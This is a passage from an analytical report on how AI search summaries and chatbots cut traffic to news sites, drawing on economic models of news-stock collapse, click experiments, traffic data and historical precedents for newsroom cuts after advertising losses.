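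If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain no information, and someone would gain by paying for it again, so no stable outcome exists. Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this paradox by adding noise in the form of random changes in the asset's supply. Traders who didn't pay can't tell whether a high price means good news or a shortage, so those who paid keep enough of an advantage to cover the fee.

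An AI answer makes it easy to free-ride on reporting, roughly as the price makes it easy to free-ride on a trader's research. The AI's mistakes act like noise in the price. As long as the chatbot sometimes gets the fire station story wrong, a resident who cares about it has a reason to open the paper.

The comparison with the financial model fails when the stock of news reaches zero. In the financial model, when nobody has information, someone has an incentive to buy some, so the market does not stay uninformed. In the news model, the stock stays at zero because the authors assume that starting to report from an empty stock costs far more than it earns.

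### Why "good enough" AI could be enough

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that hallucinations, false statements that AI systems make up, currently slow the shift away from news outlets. Li agrees that this effect is partial and will weaken as accuracy improves. If AI became reliable enough for people to get all their news from it, *λ* would be 1 and outlets would earn nothing from visits. In the calibration, collapse happens well before that, when about half of people's news time goes to intermediaries.

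For this to happen, AI only has to be "good enough" at summarising what reporters have already published; it doesn't have to be able to do a reporter's job. The authors see the greatest danger in the period when AI can replace a visit to the newspaper but not its reporting. In the July 2026 newspaper column *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026) write that the world is now in that period, because people are still better than AI at investigative work. Both accept that this lead may narrow.

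In the Canadian test of four chatbots, the answers could often replace the news article, which supports part of the argument. Whether readers actually stop visiting news sites, and whether newsrooms shrink as a result, are factual questions that can't be answered from the model.

### Other income, reputation and overlap

Outlets in the model earn money only from visits. The paper acknowledges that real publishers combined advertising with subscriptions, but leaves subscriptions out on the grounds that the business model is limited. If subscribers and donors paid, for each story, a fifth of what it would earn without intermediaries, the factor 1 − *λ* would become 1.2 − *λ*, and the stock would survive until *λ* passed 0.70 instead of 0.50. If they paid half, the stock would survive even if nobody visited an outlet's pages. The Baltimore Banner, with its many subscribers, may be able to reach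 that level, but few small weeklies could.

The model also leaves out reputation, so an outlet gains no future readers from good work today. The paper notes that adding reputation might be an important extension. The French data, in which outlets with more original work had larger audiences, suggest that it matters. It would give outlets another reason to invest in reporting, as long as readers can still see which outlet did the work.

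The model also assumes that each outlet produces information no other outlet has, so every cut in output is a loss to the public. This is nearly true of a town council meeting with one reporter in the room, but not of a presidential press conference, where a hundred reporters hear the same words and the public loses little if ten stay home. The model therefore probably overstates the danger to national news and fits local news better. Evidence from US bond markets is consistent with this, since losing a daily paper measurably raised borrowing costs only in counties with few papers.

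Whether the stock can collapse depends most on how *v*/*c* behaves when the stock is nearly empty. In the calibration, *v*/*c* rises with the cube of the stock, so it is tiny when the stock is small, and a small stock cannot sustain itself. If the ratio rose with the square root instead, even a very small stock would attract some reporting, and a positive stock would remain for any *λ* below 1. A rising *λ* would still shrink the stock, but there would be no tipping point and no trap. The authors say that they concentrate on the case in which collapse is stable.

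There is reason to doubt that the stock of news would fall to zero. Most news events in the French data began with official or other public sources, which would go on publishing even if every newspaper closed. A realistic collapse would leave plenty of official information, such as the council's vote on the fire station, but very little that anyone had uncovered, such as the chief's memo.

### AI firms that plan ahead

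Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet treat *λ* as a number set by technology, but AI firms can choose how much of a story to repeat and how prominently to link to it. A firm that depends on fresh news has a reason not to put news publishers out of business. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest in a footnote that a monopolist would hold back for this reason, while competing firms might not, but they leave the question for later work. Some AI companies already pay for news, including OpenAI, which has a deal with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, according to Gioino's *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade* (2026).

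*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) works out the question in a related model of all web content open to crawlers, the programs that automatically fetch pages for search engines and AI companies. Each AI search engine chooses an extraction rate, similar to *λ*, which measures how much of what a page is worth the engine captures for itself instead of passing readers on to the publisher. In Peyronnet's numerical example, the open web dies out if the average rate stays above 0.74.

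One engine that cares about its long-run average payoff chooses a rate of 0.54, which by the paper's formula leaves the open web at 63% of its maximum size, compared with 92% if engines kept nothing. Two such engines choose 0.62 and leave 52%, five choose 0.69 and leave 36%, and fifty choose 0.72 and leave 14%. The web shrinks as engines are added because each one gets the whole benefit of taking a little more but bears only part of the damage, as in overfishing. In this model, the web survives when engines plan for the long run, but competition among them removes most of the benefit of that planning.

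Engines that consider only the quality of today's answers do worse, although one with no competitors survives. It stops at 0.70, where the best publishers begin to block it and its answers deteriorate. With seven or more such engines, each does best by taking everything, whatever the others do, and the open web collapses. Several companies now compete to supply AI answers, so a monopolist's restraint offers little protection.

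In Peyronnet's model, publishers can also leave the open web by blocking crawlers and living on subscriptions, licences or direct visitors, at a fixed cost that is the same for all of them. Better publishers leave first, because their work earns more outside and leaving costs them no more than it costs others. In the numerical example, if engines took everything, the better half of publishers would leave and the worse half would stay open to crawlers and earn nothing from search. Even the best would earn only 30% of what search traffic used to bring in. Reporting survives the collapse of the open web, but in smaller quantities and for people who pay. This outcome is less dramatic than the one Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe, but a local paper too weak to leave would still close.

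### AI that gathers news itself

In the original model, all new information comes from outlets that depend on visits for revenue. That assumption would no longer hold if an AI system read every council transcript and reported what changed, because the system would add to the stock of news without needing people to visit a newspaper's page.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how machine-made knowledge affects a similar trap. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, but nobody rewards them for it. Accurate AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile. Each person makes better decisions today, but the common stock of knowledge shrinks, and if the advice is accurate enough, it always shrinks to nothing. If AI can also produce new data, the trap remains as long as those data aren't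 a perfect substitute for human effort, but some knowledge survives the collapse.

The news model can be changed in a similar way by adding a steady flow of 0.35 per period that does not depend on visits. This is about 8% of what outlets produce at the start, and could come from machines or a publicly funded broadcaster. With *λ* at 0.2, the tipping point disappears and the stock recovers from any temporary shock. But the added flow cannot make up for a permanent loss of visits. If *λ* stays at 0.6, it sustains a stock of only about 0.5, a twelfth of the original. It is hard to say how much AI could add beyond summaries of recorded meetings.

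### Numbers that nobody has measured

Li mainly objects that, without realistic parameter values, readers cannot tell how large the effects might be or which of them matter most. The authors acknowledge this and list the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries capture as one thing researchers should measure. The threshold of 0.50 therefore depends on values chosen to draw a graph. With the decay rate *δ* at 0.5 instead of 0.75, for example, it would be 0.67. News probably loses its value faster than most knowledge, which lowers the threshold, but there is no estimate of the rate for local reporting.

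Visits are easier to count than the intermediated share. Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. This does not translate directly into a change in *λ*, because *λ* covers all the time people spend looking for news, including on visits that don't come through a search engine. If Google traffic fell by a third, an outlet that gets a fifth of its visits from Google would lose about 7% of its visits, and one that gets three-fifths would lose 20%.

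## How AI answers reduce visits to news sites

When a resident searches Google for "why is the fire station closing", Google retrieves matching pages, and for some queries a language model uses them to write a summary called an AI Overview. In 2025, the overview highlighted up to three sources beside the text on a desktop computer, but a reader on a phone might have to tap "Show more" to see any. The reader can then open a source, open an ordinary result, search again or leave. Researchers call a search "zero-click" if the reader opens nothing.

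Chatbots work in a similar way when they search the web. Otherwise, they answer from what they learned in training and usually give no link.

### What the answers contain

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested how much of a news story AI answers convey. They first asked a cheap and an advanced model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 2,267 prominent Canadian stories, with web search off. When a story was old enough to be in the training data, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of it, and 82% of answers cited no source. The models did far worse on stories from after their training, so they had probably learned about the earlier ones from published text. The audit can't show whether that text was a newspaper article, a news agency dispatch or Wikipedia.

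The researchers then turned on web search for the cheaper models and asked them questions about 140 long articles that seven outlets had published in February 2026, phrasing each question as an ordinary reader might, without naming the outlet. In this test, 54 to 81% of answers could stand in for the article, with ChatGPT lowest and Gemini highest. An answer counted as a substitute if it covered some of the article's distinctive reporting, such as named people and key findings.

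Most of these answers would replace the article only for a reader who wanted the gist. Across the four chatbots, 57% of answers paraphrased part of the article's reporting, 8% followed it closely and under 2% copied it word for word. About half of the answers that covered the reporting differed from the article on at least one point, though some of these may have correctly followed another outlet's account. Language models graded the answers, and the researchers checked only 100 of the grades by hand.

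Paywalls made little difference, as the chatbots covered 64% of articles from paywalled outlets and 70% of those from free ones. The researchers think this is mostly because free sites had published the same facts. In one spot check, Claude found what the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled apartment project but credited Toronto Life, a free secondary source. But when the question mentioned the original outlet and requested citations, the chatbots named that outlet in 74 to 97% of answers.

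### What people do after reading them

The audit examined answers but not how readers respond to them. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the panel's searches produced an overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, and on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to those pages. On pages without an overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

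Part of that gap could reflect the kind of question people asked. Long queries and those beginning with "why" or "how" trigger overviews more often, and people may be less likely to click after such searches even without an overview. The gap remained after Pew's researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each panelist's habits, but they couldn't adjust for everything. They also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown an overview.

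Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used the desktop browsing records of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website after 31.1% of Google queries but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74% never followed a link from it during that period. The comparison is uneven because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. The links people did follow from ChatGPT were much less likely than those from Google to lead to a site that relies on advertising.

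### An experiment that hid the overviews

An experiment is needed to separate the effect of the overview from the effect of the question being searched. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited US participants in January 2026 to install a Chrome browser extension, which randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. The first group used Google as usual. For the second, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. For the third, it redirected all searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

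PPC Land, a trade site for search marketers, describes the results in the June 2026 revision. Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked on an average of 0.37 outside links, 39.8% fewer than the 0.62 for people whose overviews were hidden. Showing the overview raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. The two groups clicked equally often on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

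The entire effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put 87% of them. Publishers lost visits, but clicks on Google's ads stayed the same. Links inside the overviews did little to make up the loss. They produced about 8% of all clicks, Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket.

The participants were not typical searchers. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had to use Google as their main search engine, use Chrome as their only browser and have a recent history of active browsing. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 entered the experiment. The researchers did not observe searches on phones, where an overview can fill the screen and hide its sources, so the loss may be larger there. In the April version of the paper, the effect was larger among people older than the median age of 37 and among those comfortable with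 AI tools. The researchers counted clicks to websites of every kind and did not report news sites separately.

The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group dropped out or got around the redirection. Those who stayed averaged 0.36 clicks on outside links per search, compared with 0.53 in the group that used Google as usual, counting searches with and without overviews.

### Wikipedia before and after

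Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to the same Wikipedia articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024. They matched 499,927 English articles with German versions and 530,873 with French ones. They compared languages because Google made AI overviews the default in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. Americans account for about 40% of visits to English Wikipedia, while readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe.

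In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, or 84.3% of its earlier traffic. The average German version fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. The German decline is used to estimate how much seasons and other common changes would have reduced English traffic without AI overviews. Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives 0.945, so English articles received 5.45% fewer visits than they would have otherwise. The French comparison gives a 4.82% reduction. The estimated total loss is about 100 million visits a month.

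This method assumes that traffic in the two languages would otherwise have followed the same trend. A test that assumed the change came in March 2024 found no effect, which supports the assumption. But the result stays statistically significant only if the languages drifted apart for other reasons by no more than 40% of the largest drift before May (35% for French). A larger drift could account for the result, for example if Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans did.

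### Why one estimate is 40% and the other 5%

Agarwal and Sen measure the loss on searches that show an overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measure the loss across all search visits to a site, including visits from countries without overviews and from searches that didn't trigger one. Both results can be converted to a rough loss in US search visits. If overviews appear on 41% of searches and remove 39.8% of the clicks there, a US website loses about 16% of its search visits (0.41 × 0.398). If Wikipedia's loss of about 5.1% came entirely from the 40% of its readers who are American, they made about 13% fewer search visits. Google also introduced overviews in other countries later in 2024, so the American loss on Wikipedia is probably somewhat lower than 13%.

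AI overviews were less common in 2024 than in 2026, and Pew found them on 18% of all searches in March 2025. But if an overview reduces visits by 39.8%, a 13% fall in visits to Wikipedia would require overviews on about a third of the American searches that might lead there. Overviews may appear more often for factual questions, which Wikipedia answers well. Otherwise, either they reduce visits to Wikipedia more per search than visits to other sites, or something else explains part of Wikipedia's loss.

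### Falling traffic at news sites

Neither study covers news sites in particular. The evidence on those comes mainly from Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, and Chartbeat, which counts page views for the publishers that buy its analytics. Tobitt (2026) analyzed Similarweb's figures in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, published by the British trade publication Press Gazette. Flynn and Fischer (2026) chart another Similarweb series in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, published by the news site Axios.

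| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | −37% |
| Visits to those sites from search | July 2024 to July 2026 | −42% |
| Visits to the ten biggest US news sites | July 2025 to July 2026 | −15% |
| Visits to top US news sites (Axios chart) | November 2024 to August 2026 | −30% |
| All page views, publishers worldwide | 2024 to 2025, weekly averages | −6% |
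| Page views from Google Search, publishers worldwide | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Google Search referrals, hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |

The steepest falls in total visits are measured from months when news traffic was unusually high. In July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Joe Biden left the presidential race. Americans voted that November. Traffic to news sites would have fallen from those peaks even without AI. The ten biggest sites lost 32% of their visits in the two years after July 2024, with a fall of about 20% in the first year, straight after the peak, and 15% of the remainder in the second.

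By contrast, the decline in visits from search has sped up. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, using Chartbeat's data, that the latest annual fall in referrals, meaning visits through a link on another service, was twice as steep as the one before. The spread of AI search could explain this change, which came two years after the election peak, too late for the peak to be the cause.

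Tobitt's list also includes only the 50 biggest sites in July 2026, so it omits any that shrank enough to drop off it, which makes the average fall look smaller than it was. Changes in traffic varied widely between sites. *Top US news sites lost 32% of traffic since 2024* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that CNN's search visits fell by 61% in two years, while the New York Times had as many visits in July 2026 as in July 2023.

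Publishers' own figures tend to be worse, and publishers in dispute with Google have reason to pick the worst. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the largest fall, not the average. The US publisher Ziff Davis reported that its unpaid referrals from Google fell about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

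Chatbots return very little of this traffic. Generative AI services supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the top 50 US sites, ranging from 0.2% at the New York Times to 1.7% at Reuters. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* puts chatbots' share at under 1% of page views, even after ChatGPT referrals more than tripled in a year.

### How much of the fall overviews explain

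The top 50 sites got about 30% of their visits from search in July 2026, so if overviews remove 16% of search visits, they remove about 5% of all visits. In the April version of the experiment, people who saw overviews averaged 51 clicks from Google to outside sites over two weeks, and people who didn't averaged 60. Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 15%, which is close to the 16% figure.

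AI Overviews alone can't explain a 42% fall in search visits. Even if they appeared on every search and reduced visits by 39.8% each time, the total fall would be 39.8%.

Most of the lost visits were from sources other than search, such as people typing the address or following a link on social media. For every 100 visits to the top 50 sites in July 2024, roughly 33 came from search and 67 from elsewhere. Two years later, those numbers had fallen to about 19 and 44. Visits from elsewhere were therefore down by a third, and an overview can't directly stop someone from typing a newspaper's address. These numbers are rough because the 30% is an average across sites of very different sizes.

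In Chartbeat's data, by contrast, only search traffic fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, while its clients' traffic from direct visits, social media and links within their own sites stayed roughly stable. This series is a better guide to AI's effect because it covers clients around the world and compares whole years instead of starting from a peak month. However, it counts page views rather than readers, so a few loyal readers who open more articles can hide the loss of many occasional ones.

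Some of the unexplained fall in search visits may come from people who no longer search on Google. Shi and colleagues found that households made about 39% fewer conventional searches five to seven months after they began using ChatGPT regularly, compared with households that hadn't yet started. The households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused the drop. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts in February 2025, conventional searches didn't detectably change overall, but households that had searched little before cut theirs by 36%.

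ChatGPT reached at most 8% of the households in a month, so its effect on Google was small then, but it may be much larger now. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 OpenAI report that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. If all of those searches would otherwise have gone to Google, Google has lost about one search in six. Combined with the 16% loss from overviews, that would mean news sites lost about 30% of their search visits. Even this generous estimate for chatbots leaves part of the 42% decline to the election peak and other causes, such as changes in how Google ranks pages.

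AI could also reduce visits in ways that a two-week experiment can't detect. Someone who finds the local paper through a search may later subscribe or return directly, and each lost first visit removes that chance. People may also be using AI Mode for more of their searches, and it led to fewer clicks than overviews did.

The size of AI's share matters in the model of information collapse. In its illustrative example, a 5% cut in the time people spend on outlets' own pages shrinks the stable stock of news by about 3%, while a 37% cut shrinks it by about 40% and brings it close to collapse. The evidence supports a loss from AI overviews near the 5% figure, plus a further loss from chatbots that nobody has measured well.

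### Google's reply

Google disputes that its overviews harm publishers. According to PPC Land, Google said Pew's study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", and its vice president Nick Fox said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". Another vice president, Liz Reid, argued that the clicks people still make after an overview are of higher quality. Google also says overviews make searching easier, which could lead people to search more and visit more sites.

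The complaint about Pew's queries has some merit, since the panel's searches that produced overviews asked different kinds of questions from those that didn't. It doesn't apply to the experiment, which randomly assigned who saw overviews and found a similar loss.

The results did not support the claim about quality either. If overviews mainly removed visits in which people glanced at a page and left, the remaining visits would be longer on average. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the two groups in how long people stayed on the sites they opened, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they pressed the back button.

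The evidence on the number of searches is weaker. People who saw overviews made about 98 searches each in two weeks, about five more than people who didn't. The margin of error is about 17 searches either way, so overviews could have increased searching by a fifth without the experiment detecting it. Publishers would still have lost visits, because people who saw overviews made fewer clicks in total.

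Participants rated their satisfaction with Google and the ease of finding information almost identically with and without overviews. These ratings don't rule out a benefit to readers, because few participants noticed any change, and a general rating after two weeks would probably miss a few seconds saved on each search.

### Local and breaking news

It is unclear how often overviews appear for local or breaking news. For news in general, Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google's AI-generated search results* reports an early count by Semrush, a search marketing company, which found overviews on 0.1% of news-related result pages when they appeared on fewer than 0.5% of all pages. If news searches are still only a fifth as likely as others to show an overview, about 8% of them would now show one. Overviews would then remove about 3% of visits from news searches, and about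 1% of all visits to a site that gets 30% of its visits from such searches. The ratio is too old to rely on, but it shows that the 5% estimate could be too high for news.

In the experiment, the loss also varied by type of search. It was large for searches seeking information but not statistically distinguishable from zero for searches seeking a particular website. A resident who types the name of the local paper is therefore likely to reach it. A resident who types "why is the fire station closing" is more likely to see an overview, because Pew found overviews more common for searches that begin with "why" and for searches that contain a noun and a verb.

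Chatbots may be less of a threat to local stories so far, though the evidence is indirect. In the browsing records, people used ChatGPT while reading news less often than they used Google. Bridgman and Owen took their stories only from national outlets and warn that models may know less about local ones. But when the chatbots in their study mentioned outlets, they named large free ones such as the public broadcaster CBC, and almost never the regional papers of Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver.

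Local papers may still have more to lose because many have small websites. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports from Chartbeat's data that search referrals fell over two years by 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000. These groups include magazines and advice sites from many countries as well as newspapers. Large sites have more readers who know them by name, which may protect them. A 60% fall is more than overviews would cause even if they appeared on every search, so small sites must also be losing search visits for other reasons.

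## Newsroom budgets: what lost visits take away and what AI tools give back

When readers stop visiting a newspaper's website, the number of reporters it loses depends on how much each visit earns and how much of the paper's income comes from the site. AI tools can make up for some of the loss if they save reporters time and owners keep them on staff.

### From a visit to a salary

Publishers price online ads per thousand impressions, where an impression is one ad appearing on one screen. An industry blog post, *Digital Advertising Trends for Publishers* (2025), puts the rate at $2 to $8 for ads placed by automated auctions on general websites and $30 to $50 for ads the publisher sells directly. These rates are rough, and local rates may differ.

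The median publisher turned 0.6% of its visitors into subscribers, according to 2022 research on 166 publishers by INMA, a trade association, cited in *Everyone's bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (Grant, 2026).

A web-only local site with 5,000 page views a day is about the middle of the range that Chartbeat counts as small. If each page carried one directly sold ad at $40 per thousand impressions and two automated ads at $5, the site would earn $50 per thousand page views, or $91,250 a year. If 100,000 different people visited in a year and 0.6% of them subscribed at $44, the price of the local weekly in Finneman's example, subscriptions would add $26,400. If the site had no other costs, the total of $117,650 would pay for 1.26 reporters at the earlier estimate of $93,300 each.

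Two-thirds of the newspaper executives in Grant's August 2026 poll said Google search supplied a third of their traffic or less. If the example site gets a third of its visits from search and loses 60% of those, as small publishers did over two years in the Chartbeat data, it loses a fifth of all its visits. If income falls in proportion, the site loses $23,530 a year, a quarter of the cost of a reporter. AI Overviews would account for only about $6,300 of that, or a fifteenth of the cost of a reporter, on the earlier estimate that they remove 16% of search visits.

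At the same rates and dependence on search, a larger site with about 25,000 page views a day would have enough income for five reporters instead of six if its search visits fell by 47%, the drop Axios gives for medium-sized publishers.

A print weekly with the same web traffic loses a similar amount of money but a much smaller share of its income. The size of that share depends on how much of the paper's income comes from online, and the national figures vary widely. According to Pew Research Center's *Share of newspaper advertising revenue coming from digital advertising*, publicly traded newspaper companies earned 39% of their advertising revenue online in 2020, up from 17% in 2011. A forecast by the advertising group WPP, reported by the Courier-Herald, implies that the share for all US newspapers will soon exceed 90%, but national papers with large online audiences probably account for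 much of that. The table uses 39% for the weekly and assumes it has 3,000 print subscribers paying $44 each and sells no online subscriptions.

| | Web-only site | Print weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Web advertising | $91,250 | $91,250 |
| Online subscriptions | $26,400 | none |
| Print subscriptions | none | $132,000 |
| Print advertising | none | $142,700 |
| Total income | $117,650 | $365,950 |
| Loss if 60% of search visits disappear | $23,530 | $18,250 |
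| Loss as a share of income | 20% | 5% |
| Loss in reporters' pay and overhead | 0.25 | 0.20 |

WPP expects print advertising in US newspapers to fall by 45.3% in a single year. A fall of that size would cost the weekly about $64,600, three and a half times what it loses from search. Its costs are rising as well. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the price of newsprint rose nearly 18% over the past year.

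Small nonprofit newsrooms depend even less on visits in the short run, because philanthropy is the main source of income for some of them (Poynter, 2026). *Revenue & Expenses* (Holcomb, 2026) puts the median revenue of Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) members at $525,000 in 2025, nearly the same as the year before. Members with revenue under $2 million also gained web visitors in 2025, against the general trend (INN, 2026).

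### Why income has fallen less than visits

Local publishers' experience suggests that the example is too pessimistic in assuming that a site losing a fifth of its visits loses a fifth of its online income. In AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*, Fran Wills, who runs the Local Media Consortium, a cooperative of hundreds of local publishers, says that traffic at local media companies has fallen by 25 to 50%. But in the consortium's survey, described in MediaPost's *Whipping Up Advertising*, 47% of publishers said their digital revenue rose in 2025 and 19% said it fell. For online advertising alone, 37% reported an increase and 23% a decrease.

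Publishers can partly make up for lost visits by earning more from the remaining ones. Some local outlets have replaced display ads with video ads that pay more, according to AdExchanger. The consortium also runs a shared marketplace for its members' ad space, and credits the marketplace with about $4 million in revenue last year for a test group of 20 to 25 publishers. That averages $160,000 to $200,000 per publisher, roughly the cost of two reporters, though the consortium benefits from a high estimate.

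The visits that disappear may also be worth less than average. Grant reports that Syracuse.com, a local news site in New York State, lost 36% of its article placements in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, after Google changed the feed's rules in February 2026. But the losses were concentrated in Florida and California, and the site's New York audience held steady. A local advertiser, such as a Syracuse car dealer, loses nothing when people in Florida stop reading. Grant also cites data from Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace, in which requests to fill ad slots on news and politics pages fell by 7% in 2025, half the average decline across all topics.

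UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Nicolas Padilla and colleagues of more than a million US users' desktop browsing in 2022 and 2023. People who started using chatbots searched as much as before for about five months, and then their searches fell by 21.7%. Their browsers also loaded fewer display ads, with the drop concentrated among the people who shopped online most. Advertisers pay more to reach those people, so a site that loses them loses more revenue than the average ad rate suggests. Early chatbot users were probably unusual, and the effect may be weaker now that far more people use chatbots.

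### What owners cut when advertising income falls

Newspapers have lost advertising to new technology before. The closest precedent is Craigslist, whose gradual spread across the country Gao and colleagues also used to study newspaper closures. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021) tracks more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010 and compares changes at papers whose county got Craigslist with changes at papers elsewhere. Craigslist went first to big, well-connected places, so the study adjusts for population and the number of local internet providers. After that adjustment, the state of the local newspaper did not predict when Craigslist would arrive. Because Craigslist carried no news, the effect of losing advertising can be separated from other effects of the internet.

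After Craigslist arrived, the average paper cut 1.2 of its roughly 21 jobs, or 6%. The cuts came from papers with a dedicated classified-ads manager, a sign that they relied on those ads, and these papers cut about 14% of their jobs. The job counts come from an industry yearbook that lists mostly managers and editors, so the effect on ordinary reporters may have been different.

Papers that relied on classifieds lost about 0.15 politics editors each relative to other papers, when the average paper had only 0.63. They did not significantly reduce the number of sports or entertainment editors, and the number of pages in an average issue did not change. Articles mentioning local candidates for Congress became less common, while mentions of national party leaders, whom a paper can cover with news agency copy, held up. The 2021 draft estimates that mentions of local candidates fell by about 30%.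 *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, gives 12%, probably because the estimates were revised before the study was published that year.

The study found no effect of Craigslist on the number of newspapers. Gao and colleagues found that Craigslist made closures more likely, but their count of closures included dailies that had only cut back their publishing days. The results are consistent if Craigslist mostly shrank newspapers instead of closing them.

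France provides a cleaner measure of how newsroom size follows advertising. In 1967 the government announced that it would allow a few minutes of television advertising a day. National newspapers carried ads for brands that could move to television, while local papers relied more on classifieds and ads from local shops. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Angelucci and Cagé, 2017) compared the two groups from 1960 to 1974. National papers' advertising revenue fell by 24% relative to that of local papers, and the number of journalists they employed fell by 21%. The space they gave to news did not change, and they cut their subscription prices by 11%.

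The authors' model explains why a newspaper would cut both its reporting staff and its prices. A newspaper hires reporters partly to attract readers, whose attention it sells to advertisers. When advertisers pay less per reader, each additional reader is worth less, so the newspaper spends less on reporting. The readers who valued reporting most then lose interest, and the newspaper has to lower its price to keep the rest.

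Newspapers in France sold about as many copies as before, so their total income must have fallen by less than 24%. Their newsrooms therefore shrank about as fast as their income, and perhaps faster. If the example weekly responded as the French papers did, its 8% loss of advertising income through search would reduce its number of journalists by about 7%.

A related study by Angelucci, Cagé and Michael Sinkinson covers the arrival of television in US cities between 1944 and 1964. Television took both readers and advertising from newspapers, so it resembles AI answers more closely than Craigslist does. Newspapers printed less news overall, and original reporting fell the most.

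When newspapers lost advertisers in 1960s France, and later to Craigslist in the United States, owners kept printing about as much news but employed fewer people to produce it. Language models make this much cheaper to do because they can fill the space that the missing reporters leave. However, those newspapers kept most of their readers, at least at first. A publisher that loses casual visitors from search may instead spend more on reporting for its loyal readers, since they now provide most of its income.

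### How publishers have responded since ChatGPT

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) has the best data on what news companies did in the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Its main sample is 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC, ESPN and the celebrity news site TMZ, and no small local papers. Even the smallest site had about 450,000 visits a day, roughly a hundred times the traffic of the example site. The main analysis ends in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, so it provides little evidence about what publishers did after losing search visits.

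The researchers counted new job advertisements each month and separated editorial roles from all others. Advertisements of both kinds fell after the pandemic, but editorial ones fell more slowly, so their share rose. Relative to other roles, each publisher advertised about 7.6 more editorial jobs a month than before ChatGPT. This is evidence against the idea that large publishers rushed to replace writers with AI. But job advertisements don't show layoffs, so a publisher that lays off 20 reporters and advertises for five new ones with different skills would look healthy in these data.

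The researchers also compared the code of the publishers' web pages with that of the 100 biggest retail sites over the same period. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew 68% more than on the retail sites, and advertising and tracking components grew 50% more. Elements that mark up articles fell 31%, though that result is on the edge of statistical significance. The Internet Archive's records show no growth in the number of article pages, while the number of image files rose substantially.

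Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move toward content that a language model can't easily copy. Publishers may have added the advertising components simply to earn more from each remaining visit. We also can't tell from the added buttons and images whether a site did more reporting. But the flat text output suggests that big publishers had not begun mass-producing articles with AI by early 2024.

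Since then, some publishers have blamed layoffs and sales on the loss of search traffic. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in 2025 after its search visits fell by 55% in three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Vox Media, which owned The Verge, began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". These statements are weaker evidence than the studies of Craigslist and French television. About two of the three years covered by Business Insider's figure came before AI Overviews, and a company cutting jobs has reason to blame something outside its control.

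The Local News Initiative reports severe layoffs in late summer 2026 at papers owned by three large chains: McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett). It points to shrinking revenue and higher costs across the industry, and does not attribute the layoffs to AI. It says total newspaper revenue is on course to fall by about 5% this year.

### What AI tools give back

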